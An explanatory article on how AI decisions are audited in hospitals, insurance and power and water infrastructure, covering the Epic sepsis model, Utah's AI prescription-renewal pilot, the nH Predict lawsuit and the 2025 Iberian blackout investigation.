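Before launch, a hospital can validate the tool locally by running it on its own past patients, or on current ones without showing staff the scores, and comparing the scores with what happened. A supplier's test results can't replace local validation, because patients, laboratories and habits differ between hospitals. After launch, the hospital monitors whether the inputs or the performance have drifted, overall and in subgroups such as dialysis patients. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends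 also tracking missing data, the number of alerts and how often staff override them.

Hospitals audit individual AI decisions through case review. A clinician who wasn't involved in the case uses the patient's record to work out what the tool displayed and when, and how staff responded. Incident reports add errors that someone noticed.

### The Epic sepsis model

Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, released a sepsis alarm in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals began using it. In 2021, a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published an independent test of the alarm in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. The team examined 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and compared those that had scored high enough for an alert with those in which patients developed sepsis.

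Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The model missed 1,709 of them, or 67 per cent, although it flagged 18 per cent of all stays. Only about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. The model's AUC (area under the curve) was 0.63, meaning that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis had a 63 per cent chance of scoring higher than one without. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 for outside tests of this version.

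One likely reason is that the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model was partly predicting what the doctor suspected. Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed this problem, used a different kind of model and let each hospital tune it on its own patients' data.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the old and new versions of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The new version did better in all four, with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. When the researchers set the alert level to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, up from 7 to 14 per cent. Staff would still have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find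 one case that would begin within the next 12 hours.

The results also show why a hospital can't simply copy another's settings. The score that caught 60 per cent of cases was 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia but 14 at Michigan, so Michigan would have missed more cases with Emory's alert level.

Even the 60 per cent figure excludes some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without a blood count. No alarm could have given these patients much warning, but they made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42 per cent of cases there and 54 per cent at the best site.

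The alarm's performance across age, sex, race and ethnicity groups mostly followed how common sepsis was in each group. The study did not measure whether the alarm saved lives. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 organisations still had the old one.

### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

To measure how accurate a sepsis alarm is, an auditor has to know which patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition that counts a patient whose organs begin to fail around the time staff take a culture and give antibiotics. A computer can apply this definition to hundreds of thousands of records. But the definition leaves out anyone whose infection staff never tested for or treated, and the alarm influences whom they test and treat.

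Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients would develop sepsis without early treatment. The alarm flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50. Doctors treat the 40 promptly, and 20 of them never develop organ failure. Their records show an infection that cleared up, so these 20 successful warnings count as false alarms.

Now suppose staff also order cultures and antibiotics for flagged patients who turn out to have no infection, and ten of these patients have organ trouble from another cause. Those ten now meet the definition, so their false alarms count as correct warnings.

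| | If nobody acts on alerts | After treatment prevents 20 cases | After staff also mislabel 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, recorded as sepsis | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| Flagged, recorded as no sepsis | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| Not flagged, recorded as sepsis | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that look right | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Share of sepsis apparently caught | 80% | 67% | 75% |

An auditor who sees only the final figures of 30 and 75 per cent can't tell that the alarm prevented sepsis in 20 patients or that ten of its apparent successes were mistakes.

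Wong and colleagues worried mainly about mislabelling, which would make the model look too accurate. They note that recorded sepsis rates stayed about the same after the new version was introduced, and that staff at all four sites had already been receiving alerts from the old one. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because the rate would also stay the same if 20 cases were prevented and 20 other patients were mislabelled as having sepsis.

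Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. Withholding alerts at random would also give a clear answer, but it is hard to justify once staff believe the alerts help. A more practical option is to have clinicians read a random sample of charts, without knowing whether there was an alert, and judge which patients were developing sepsis. They can recognise an infection that early treatment stopped, but they have to guess what would have happened without that treatment.

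### How many hospitals check their tools?

A federal survey suggests that most American hospitals with predictive AI do some checking. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report these shares for 2024:

| Type of check | At least some tools | All or most tools |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
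| Monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% |

*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* reports that the survey asked about evaluation with the hospital's or health system's own data. The shares of hospitals that checked all or most of their tools had risen since 2023, when they were 63 per cent for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias. Reports often confuse the two columns. For example, *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* says that only 58.1 per cent of hospitals monitored their AI after launch, but that figure matches the share that monitored all or most of it.

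The hospitals reported these results themselves, and about half of those surveyed replied. Between 15 and 21 per cent of the hospitals with predictive AI didn't know whether anyone had done a given check. Small, rural and independent hospitals, which have the fewest specialists to notice a bad tool, were less likely to test for accuracy or bias.

It isn't always clear who is responsible for checking AI in hospitals. Three quarters of hospitals said that several groups were accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This can provide useful second opinions, but it can also let each group assume that another is doing the work. The interview study *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* is named after this kind of gap. Its participants commonly reported drift, which can start with something as ordinary as new laboratory equipment.

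Hospitals also have more AI to audit. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77 per cent of hospitals used generative AI in 2025, more than double the share a year earlier. The most common use was writing notes from recordings of consultations. To audit a note, someone has to compare its claims with what the patient and doctor said, because a hospital can't calculate an AUC for it.

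Much less is known about what monitoring finds. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* mentions only a few reports on monitoring systems in use. The *framework* review cites a published result in which a tool for diagnosing COVID-19 had an AUC of about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use, varying between 0.66 and 0.74 in different parts of that period. How likely it is that this variation was chance rather than drift depends on how many patients each part included.

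Drift in a subgroup is especially hard to see when the numbers are small. Suppose 20 per cent of a sepsis alarm's alerts are normally right, and 40 alerts a month concern dialysis patients. The hospital expects eight of the 40 to be right, but the count could easily fall anywhere from three to 13 by chance. If the counts over four months are 5, 6, 5 and 6, no single month stands out. But the total is 22 rather than the expected 32, and a shortfall that large would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, one of the methods FAMOS describes, keeps a running total of such shortfalls.

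### When no clinician decides

When a radiologist reads every X-ray, hospitals can find possible AI errors by checking where the two disagree. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* considers what would happen in Britain if AI reported some normal X-rays without a radiologist. Hospitals would lose this comparison for those X-rays, so the paper suggests having radiologists read a random selection of them. Incident reports would probably not be enough, according to the paper, because people rarely report problems with medical devices. Patients whose tumours the AI missed would also have no reason to report anything until they became ill.

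In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions itself. The pilot covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as diabetes and depression, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

Physician review of Doctronic's prescription renewals becomes lighter in stages. Healthesystems reports that for the first 250 patients, a physician checks each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. A third phase follows, and Doctronic must send the state monthly reports that include the physicians' decisions.

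The state published results from the first five months in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI escalated the other 28 per cent to a physician, TechTarget reports. Physicians therefore disagreed with a recommendation to renew in six or seven of every 100 requests. In the second phase, the patient could receive the drug before anyone noticed such a disagreement.

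The 91 per cent figure is weak evidence that the AI was right, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and were judging recommendations the AI had already made. The state has begun an independent review, which would be more informative if the new reviewers decided each case before seeing the AI's recommendation.

About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic had classed its AI's disagreements with physicians as "minor-to-moderate risk" at worst. An outside team that tried to make the system misbehave found potential weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. With only 250 patients, the absence of serious incidents does not rule out serious harm in 1 per cent of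 cases.

Utah's medical licensing board asked for the AI prescribing pilot to be suspended. The AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. That reply addresses concerns about the first phase, but not about the later phase, when physicians review renewals only after they are issued.

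The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (6 May 2026) discusses whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Access matters for auditing as well as safety, because an AI and a physician who see only the patient's answers will both miss a new kidney problem she forgets to mention.

### Who denied the claim?

In health insurance, the person who most needs a decision audited is usually an outsider in a dispute over money with the organisation that made it. The best-documented case involves nH Predict, a tool from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth. It uses data on similar patients to estimate how long someone will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility after leaving hospital.

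In a lawsuit that began in 2023, patients and families allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of physicians to deny care under Medicare Advantage, the private version of the federal insurance for older people. They also allege that more than 90 per cent of the denials patients appealed were reversed (Zachary, 2026, *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*).

Even if true, that figure would not show how many denials were wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 claims, ten patients appeal and nine win. If the appeals were decided correctly, at least nine denials were wrong, but nobody has examined the other 990. The error rate could be anywhere from 0.9 to 99.9 per cent. An auditor would need a random sample of all denials, including those that patients accepted because they were too ill or tired to appeal.

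UnitedHealth denies the allegations. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for planning a patient's care and discharge. According to the memorandum, the nurses and therapists who work as care coordinators can approve cover, but only physicians can deny it, after an individual review and without relying on nH Predict. The company does say that coordinators use the tool to help set the dates on which they review whether a patient still needs to stay.

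Those dates could affect denials even if the rest of UnitedHealth's account is correct. Suppose two patients each need 30 days of care, and every review has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly ending cover. The tool predicts 28 days for the first patient, who has one review on day 28. It predicts 14 days for the second, who has reviews on days 14, 21 and 28. The second patient's risk of wrongly losing cover is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the first. No physician has looked at the prediction in either case, and an auditor who examined only the denial would see an ordinary medical review.

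To detect this effect, an auditor would need to compare predictions, review dates and outcomes across many patients. U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) gives the plaintiffs some of the evidence they would need to understand how the tool was used. UnitedHealth must hand over:

- documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to replace physicians' decisions, along with the developers' names;
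- policies and training material for reviewing nursing-facility claims, going back to 2017, before UnitedHealth used the tool;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on this care;
- records of how the company's internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool;
- projected savings on this type of care from buying naviHealth.

UnitedHealth doesn't have to disclose the tool's source code, data, rules or underlying medical guidelines. A technical audit would be expected to cover these, but they are less relevant to the legal question. The court had already dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main remaining question is whether UnitedHealth broke a promise in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. Pay records and emails may be better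 evidence of that than code. The case may therefore establish who made the denials but not whether they were medically right.

The order also cites a 2024 Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for such care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show how much was due to the tool and how much to naviHealth's staff and procedures, which were introduced at the same time.

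In September 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the plaintiffs' deadline for disclosing expert evidence to 14 October (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). The court had not yet allowed the case to proceed as a class action, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

Since January 2024, federal rules have required Medicare Advantage insurers to judge medical necessity from the individual patient's circumstances, including medical history, physician recommendations and clinical notes. A physician or another suitable professional must review a denial on medical grounds before the insurer issues it. In February 2024, the federal Medicare agency told insurers that an algorithm may assist with these decisions, but that a predicted length of stay can't by itself justify ending coverage. Since January 2025, California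 has required that a licensed clinician, not AI, make denials based on medical necessity.

These rules specify who must decide and on what basis. Like a doctor's approval of a dose, a physician's signature on a denial doesn't prove that a real review took place, so an auditor also needs a record of how the physician reviewed the case, including whether she had seen the AI's prediction.

### What accreditors examine

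Hospitals and insurers can also invite outsiders to assess how they manage AI. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. The guidance covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, checks for risk and bias, and staff training. It recommends that hospitals check their tools but does not include independent testing of them.

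URAC, an accreditor of health plans and pharmacies, runs separate formal assessment programmes for developers and users of AI. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes going through what he calls healthcare's first AI accreditation. URAC likewise concentrates on governance, such as whether an organisation has suitable policies and oversight and can show that it follows them.

This kind of assessment can show that nobody is responsible for a tool or that a hospital has no plan for monitoring it. It is much less likely to show that a sepsis alarm has the wrong alert level or that one patient lost her nursing care because of a bad prediction.

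Accreditors could review individual AI decisions with a method they already use. Joint Commission inspectors follow selected patients through their care, reading the records and questioning the staff who treated them. They could do the same with ten randomly chosen AI outputs, including some cases where the tool raised no alarm, and ask the hospital to show what data the tool had, what staff saw and what happened to the patient. Ten cases are too few to establish an error rate, but they would quickly show whether the hospital can reconstruct a decision.

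## How is AI audited in power, water and other infrastructure?

A drug maker can hold back a suspect batch while someone checks the records, but a power grid or water network keeps running during an investigation, and each command changes the conditions for the next one. A pressure wave travels through a steel water main at about a kilometre a second, so an AI system that wrongly starts a pump could burst a pipe across town before anyone checks the logs.

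Most auditing therefore happens before launch or after a failure. To judge whether the AI model's advice was right, auditors have to replay the model and also simulate how the grid or the pipes would have responded to a different action.

### Where AI sits in a plant

Engineers often describe industrial networks with the Purdue model, which numbers the equipment from field devices (level 0) up to business computers (levels 4 and 5). Levels 0 to 3 contain most of the operational technology (OT), the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) uses the model to show where AI is or might be used. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with its Australian counterpart and agencies from five other countries. The AI uses in the table below are examples from the guidance,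 and the last column lists checks that suit the equipment at each level.

| Level | Equipment | Use of AI | Feasible audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplies data to models | Compare a sensor with a second instrument |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads | Test the frozen model on a bench; confirm which version is installed |
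| 2 | Control systems and screens for one process | Early warnings of equipment faults | Store inputs, alerts and what the screen showed; replay them |
| 3 | Site-wide systems and data archives | Maintenance predictions; advice to operators | Keep full decision records; compare predictions with later failures |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents that analyse exported data or plan work | Keep full logs; trace how the output reached the plant |

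A level 1 controller may repeat its calculation many times a second and have little memory, so storing every decision is often impractical. It can instead keep only the last minute of data, overwriting anything older, and save that minute when something unusual happens. An auditor should check what triggers the save, because a model that fails to detect a fault may also fail to trigger it.

At level 3, the plant's data archive can be misleading. To save space, many archives store a reading only when it has changed by more than a set amount. If a transformer's oil warms from 65.0 to 65.9 degrees and the archive ignores changes of less than one degree, it will still show 65.0. A model that read the sensor directly may have responded to the rise, so rerunning it on the archived data could give a different answer.

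An LLM on a business network can affect equipment it isn't connected to. If the LLM drafts a maintenance plan that wrongly postpones work on a relay, and a planner copies the plan into the work schedule, the relay may fail when it is needed. The control system's log would contain no record of the LLM's involvement.

### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA and its partners want owners to list every AI component in their operational technology and everything that depends on it, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The log should identify the AI separately from people and ordinary machines. If the AI opens a breaker through an engineer's account, the log will show that the engineer did it.

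Owners should also set safe operating bounds. Suppose a water utility lets an AI system set a pumping station's pressure anywhere from 3 to 6 bar. Switching between 3 and 6 bar every ten seconds would stay within those bounds, but the surges could break pipes. The utility also has to limit how fast the pressure changes, and a simple controller that the AI can't reprogram should enforce both limits.

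The agencies recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as the point at which the AI's outputs no longer meet performance or safety limits. Switching back is only safe if the older controls still work and staff remember how to use them, and the agencies warn that people may lose manual skills. An auditor can ask when the plant last practised running without the AI, and how long the switch took.

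When AI controls equipment instead of just advising, the agencies want owners to limit what it does without human approval. They warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They are firmer about LLMs, which "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology (OT).

The guidance acknowledges that AI decisions can be difficult to trace or explain, and that a robust audit trail may be difficult to produce even where regulations require one. It suggests that owners explore explanation tools, but calls it an "open question" whether these are adequate for OT. The doubts about explanations in medicine also apply here, and there is less time to resolve them.

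One of its examples, a fictional assessment, leaves out a risk that an auditor should notice. A company is considering using AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk it lists from bad predictions is that it might replace equipment too early. It doesn't list the risk that the AI could miss a generator that is about to fail, which could cut off supply. The company measures success by less downtime, lower maintenance costs and better overall effectiveness, and a tool could improve all three for years while missing a rare and dangerous kind of failure.

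All of this advice is voluntary.

### What regulators require

NERC writes and enforces binding reliability standards for the high-voltage grid in the continental United States, Canada and part of Mexico. Its standards apply to equipment and tasks, whether or not AI is involved. For example, certified operators must staff the control desks, and utilities must keep logs of certain security events, such as failed logins, for at least 90 days. Recorders that capture grid disturbances must have clocks accurate to within two milliseconds. A utility could meet these requirements without keeping a record of an AI system's recommendations.

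The stricter security rules apply only to equipment that NERC classes as having a medium or high impact on the grid, and NERC (2026) found that most of the OT used to generate, transmit and balance power now lies outside those classes. In March 2026, the US federal energy regulator, FERC (2026), approved 11 revised security standards that let utilities run several virtual computers on one physical machine. This could help auditors because a utility can save a complete copy of a virtual computer, including the AI model and its settings, and rerun it later.

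NERC's most urgent recent action on computing concerns large electricity users, such as data centres, not AI in control rooms. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), NERC issued an alert with seven mandatory actions after demand from large computing loads dropped suddenly or oscillated. These changes happened within seconds and left operators little or no time to respond.

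Nuclear regulators have addressed AI more directly. In September 2024, the American, British and Canadian regulators published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. They recommend more scrutiny as the consequences of failure and the AI's autonomy increase, and expect developers to keep using established methods such as several independent layers of defence. A model that schedules inspections would therefore need less evidence than one that adjusts a cooling system.

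The paper isn't binding, but US nuclear rules are, and they have long allowed only licensed operators to manipulate a reactor's controls, which leaves little room for an AI system to do so. A presidential order of May 2025 told the US regulator to overhaul its rules, so an auditor should check the current wording. Early uses have been modest. The utility PG&E, for example, introduced a generative AI tool at its Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in late 2024 to help staff search technical documents.

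Water utilities face lighter rules. A 2018 US law requires utilities serving more than 3,300 people to assess risks to their systems, including their automated controls, and to prepare emergency plans. In the EU, the AI Act's duties for safety components in water supply don't begin until December 2027.

### Reconstructing the Iberian blackout

The investigation of the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 shows what is needed to reconstruct a fast failure. Investigators did not identify AI as a cause. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report in March 2026. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing from the association of European grid operators, summarises the sequence of events.

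The main problem was excessive voltage. Grid operators control voltage partly through reactive power, which flows back and forth in an alternating-current network without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage. Many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that day, so when some disconnected, the voltage rose and caused others to disconnect.

At 12:32:57, a transformer near Granada disconnected and cut off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later the grid lost 727 megawatts near Badajoz, and within another two seconds it lost 928 megawatts across several provinces. At 12:33:19, the Spanish and Portuguese grids began to lose synchronization with the rest of Europe. The whole system had collapsed by 12:33:24, within 27 seconds of the first disconnection.

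Investigators needed measurements timed by closely synchronised clocks to establish what caused what. Phasor measurement units (PMUs) provide these, recording voltage and current many times a second. The *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, used PMU data with a reading every 20 milliseconds.

Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* gives the times of the two disconnections near Badajoz as 12:33:16.460 and 12:33:16.820, which is 360 milliseconds apart. If each substation's clock could be wrong by 200 milliseconds in either direction, nobody could be sure which came first. The panel had this problem with other events. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that some data were not synchronised accurately enough to determine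 the exact order, and that its list of disconnections might be incomplete.

A precisely timed measurement can still leave cause and effect unclear. When the first Badajoz substation disconnected, the phasor measurement unit (PMU) reading was 435.4 kilovolts. This could mean that high voltage caused the disconnection. However, a PMU calculates each value from a short stretch of the electrical wave, so, as the panel pointed out, the reading might already reflect the loss of generation. In that case, the high voltage was partly an effect of the disconnection.

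The owners of several power plants told the panel that they had no fault recordings, so the panel could not determine why those plants had disconnected before the blackout. EPRI understood that Spain had PMUs on important transmission lines but not at power plants, which made it harder to locate the source of that day's earlier oscillations (repeated swings in voltage and power). Digital Substation reports that the panel could not fully reconstruct these oscillations.

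Investigators also lacked data on small solar installations at first. In the 57 seconds before the Granada transformer disconnected, net demand on local networks rose by about 317 megawatts. In its first report, the panel could not determine whether rooftop panels had switched off, people had used more electricity, or both. Later data from two solar equipment manufacturers, which don't run the grid, showed that rooftop systems had disconnected as the voltage rose, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

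Other evidence existed but arrived late. A month after the blackout, ENTSO-E's *Data Collection for the investigation of the 28 April 2025 Iberian Blackout* (2025), a letter to the Spanish government, asked for help because power companies were reluctant to share data, citing confidentiality. The first report by the panel investigating the blackout, in October, drew on more than 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*, but some Spanish data were still missing. The panel has since recommended a permanent data-sharing framework and joint drills to check that companies can deliver standardised evidence within 24 hours of a major event.

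### What an AI adviser would add to the list

If an AI system had been advising the control room that morning, investigators would have needed all of this evidence and more.

| Question | Evidence about the grid | Extra evidence about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| What was happening? | Synchronised measurements | The readings the AI received, and how old each one was |
| What did operators know? | Alarms and audio recordings | The advice on the screen, and when it appeared |
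| What did they do? | Switching logs | Whether they followed, changed or ignored the advice |
| Why did equipment disconnect? | Fault recordings and protection settings | Any setting the AI had changed or recommended changing |
| Would another action have worked? | A model of the grid at that moment | The same AI version, to rerun on the same readings |

The age of the readings matters because operators can change the grid faster than software analyses it. According to EPRI, tools that warn operators what could go wrong next typically run every five to fifteen minutes. During one ten-minute period that day, operators switched 17 shunt reactors (coils that absorb reactive power) out of service, reconnected five lines and changed the settings of a link to France twice. That is an average of 12 actions every five minutes. Advice that was right for a five-minute-old snapshot could have been wrong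 for the grid by the time operators received it.

The record also has to separate what the software displayed at the time from what analysts found later. *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), by the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, describes a large oscillation at 12:03. The company's review of its data after the blackout found small disturbances at the same frequency going back to 10:30. An AI adviser might have spotted them 93 minutes before the large oscillation. But a supplier could rerun its model afterwards, find the warning and claim that the tool would have helped. Only a stored copy of the live output would show whether operators had received a warning.

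Investigators may not have this kind of evidence even for conventional software. EPRI found no output from the control room's decision-support tools in the investigation reports it reviewed, so it could not tell whether the tools had predicted the rise in voltage. Two Spanish power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review and had an interest in drawing attention to the grid operator's part in the blackout. The grid operator, Red Eléctrica, had the opposite interest when it stressed the power plants' failure to control voltage. These competing interests are one reason to give an independent panel the raw records of both sides.

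An AI agent would need a more detailed record, because it can run simulations, consult other software and remember earlier events. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) lists the requirements for such an agent's audit trail: traceable tool use, tamper-evident logs (such as hash chains), numbered versions of the agent's policies, a record of changes to its memory, a way for people to override the agent, and clear limits on who is responsible for what.

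The Spanish grid shows why policy versions and memory belong on this list. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt network to reach 435 kilovolts at times, while the harmonised European limit is 420. At 425 kilovolts, an agent with the Spanish limit would report a normal grid and one with the European limit would report a violation. To judge the agent's advice, an investigator would need to know which limit it was using. If the agent had also noted at 10:30 that the voltage had come close to 435 kilovolts without serious trouble, by noon it might treat such readings as harmless. EPRI describes the same tendency in people, who become less sensitive to violations when earlier ones did no damage.

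Al-Refai and colleagues want graded certification for AI agents, similar to the schemes in aviation and car safety. For now, a utility has to write its own requirements. It should synchronize the AI's log with the grid's recorders and have both save their data whenever a major disturbance occurs. The log also needs its own backup power, or a blackout could stop the recording when investigators most need it.

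### How much control should AI have?

The blackout supports the case for faster automatic control. At 12:32, about 58 per cent of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was connected. Connecting more would have lowered the voltage, but operators had to switch the reactors by hand and ran out of time. The panel recommends automatic control. If an AI adviser had proposed connecting more reactors when the Granada transformer disconnected, an operator would have had 22 seconds to read the advice, check it and act before the grid began to fall out of step.

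But this is an argument for automation, which doesn't have to use AI. A simple device can connect a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a set limit for a set time. An engineer can read that rule, test it on a bench and, where it protects people, assess it against a safety integrity level.

Fixed rules fail when events don't match the assumptions behind them. Spain and Portugal had automatic schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, a sign of too little generation. The schemes worked as designed but could not stop a collapse driven by high voltage, and EPRI notes that disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further. A learned controller might coordinate hundreds of devices in ways no engineer had thought of. But its developers would have to train and test it largely in simulation, because the collapse was the first blackout of its kind in Europe. EPRI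 reports that some grid operators' simulations leave out small generators on local networks or assume they never disconnect. A controller trained on such a simulation could learn to rely on rooftop panels that would switch off in a real emergency.

Independent protection, such as the automatic trip in the earlier pump example, is a sound safeguard for a single machine, but on a grid it can spread the problem. The panel found that some plants' overvoltage protection was set to disconnect them at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and that some acted instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Each disconnection protected one plant but raised the voltage for the others. An auditor who relies on independent protection to contain an AI system's mistakes must therefore check the protection settings across the network as well as at the AI's site.

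Google has given AI direct but limited control over cooling in its data centres. In 2016, it was using an AI system from its subsidiary DeepMind to recommend cooling settings, which operators checked and applied. By 2018, the system was applying them itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and chose the settings that it predicted would use the least energy. It discarded low-confidence actions and checked the rest against safety limits that the operators had written. The local control system then checked the commands against its own limits. Operators could switch back to conventional rules at any time. Google reported average energy savings of about 30 per cent, and said that it had given up some further savings by keeping the AI within a narrower range.

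Cooling a building leaves more room for error than balancing a grid, because the temperature takes minutes to rise and a failure is unlikely to kill anyone. The design is still a useful model for slow processes such as filling reservoirs overnight. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the operator of most of the Texas grid, is more cautious about real-time operations and describes machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for human operators.

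Advice can help grid operators if it comes early enough. The evening before the Iberian blackout, a power plant became unavailable and nobody replaced it, which left fewer plants scheduled to control voltage than on any earlier day in 2025. An adviser that flagged this would have given staff hours to check the warning and find another plant. By about 12:25 the next day, it was probably too late to add one, because the gas plant that Red Eléctrica chose needed an hour and a half to start.

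A grid operator could reasonably use AI for advice hours ahead and simple automatic devices for actions needed within seconds. Before letting a machine-learning controller act that quickly, the operator should run it for at least a year without carrying out its commands, and record every command it would have sent. Engineers can then simulate the riskiest of those commands, starting with those from times when the grid was already under strain.
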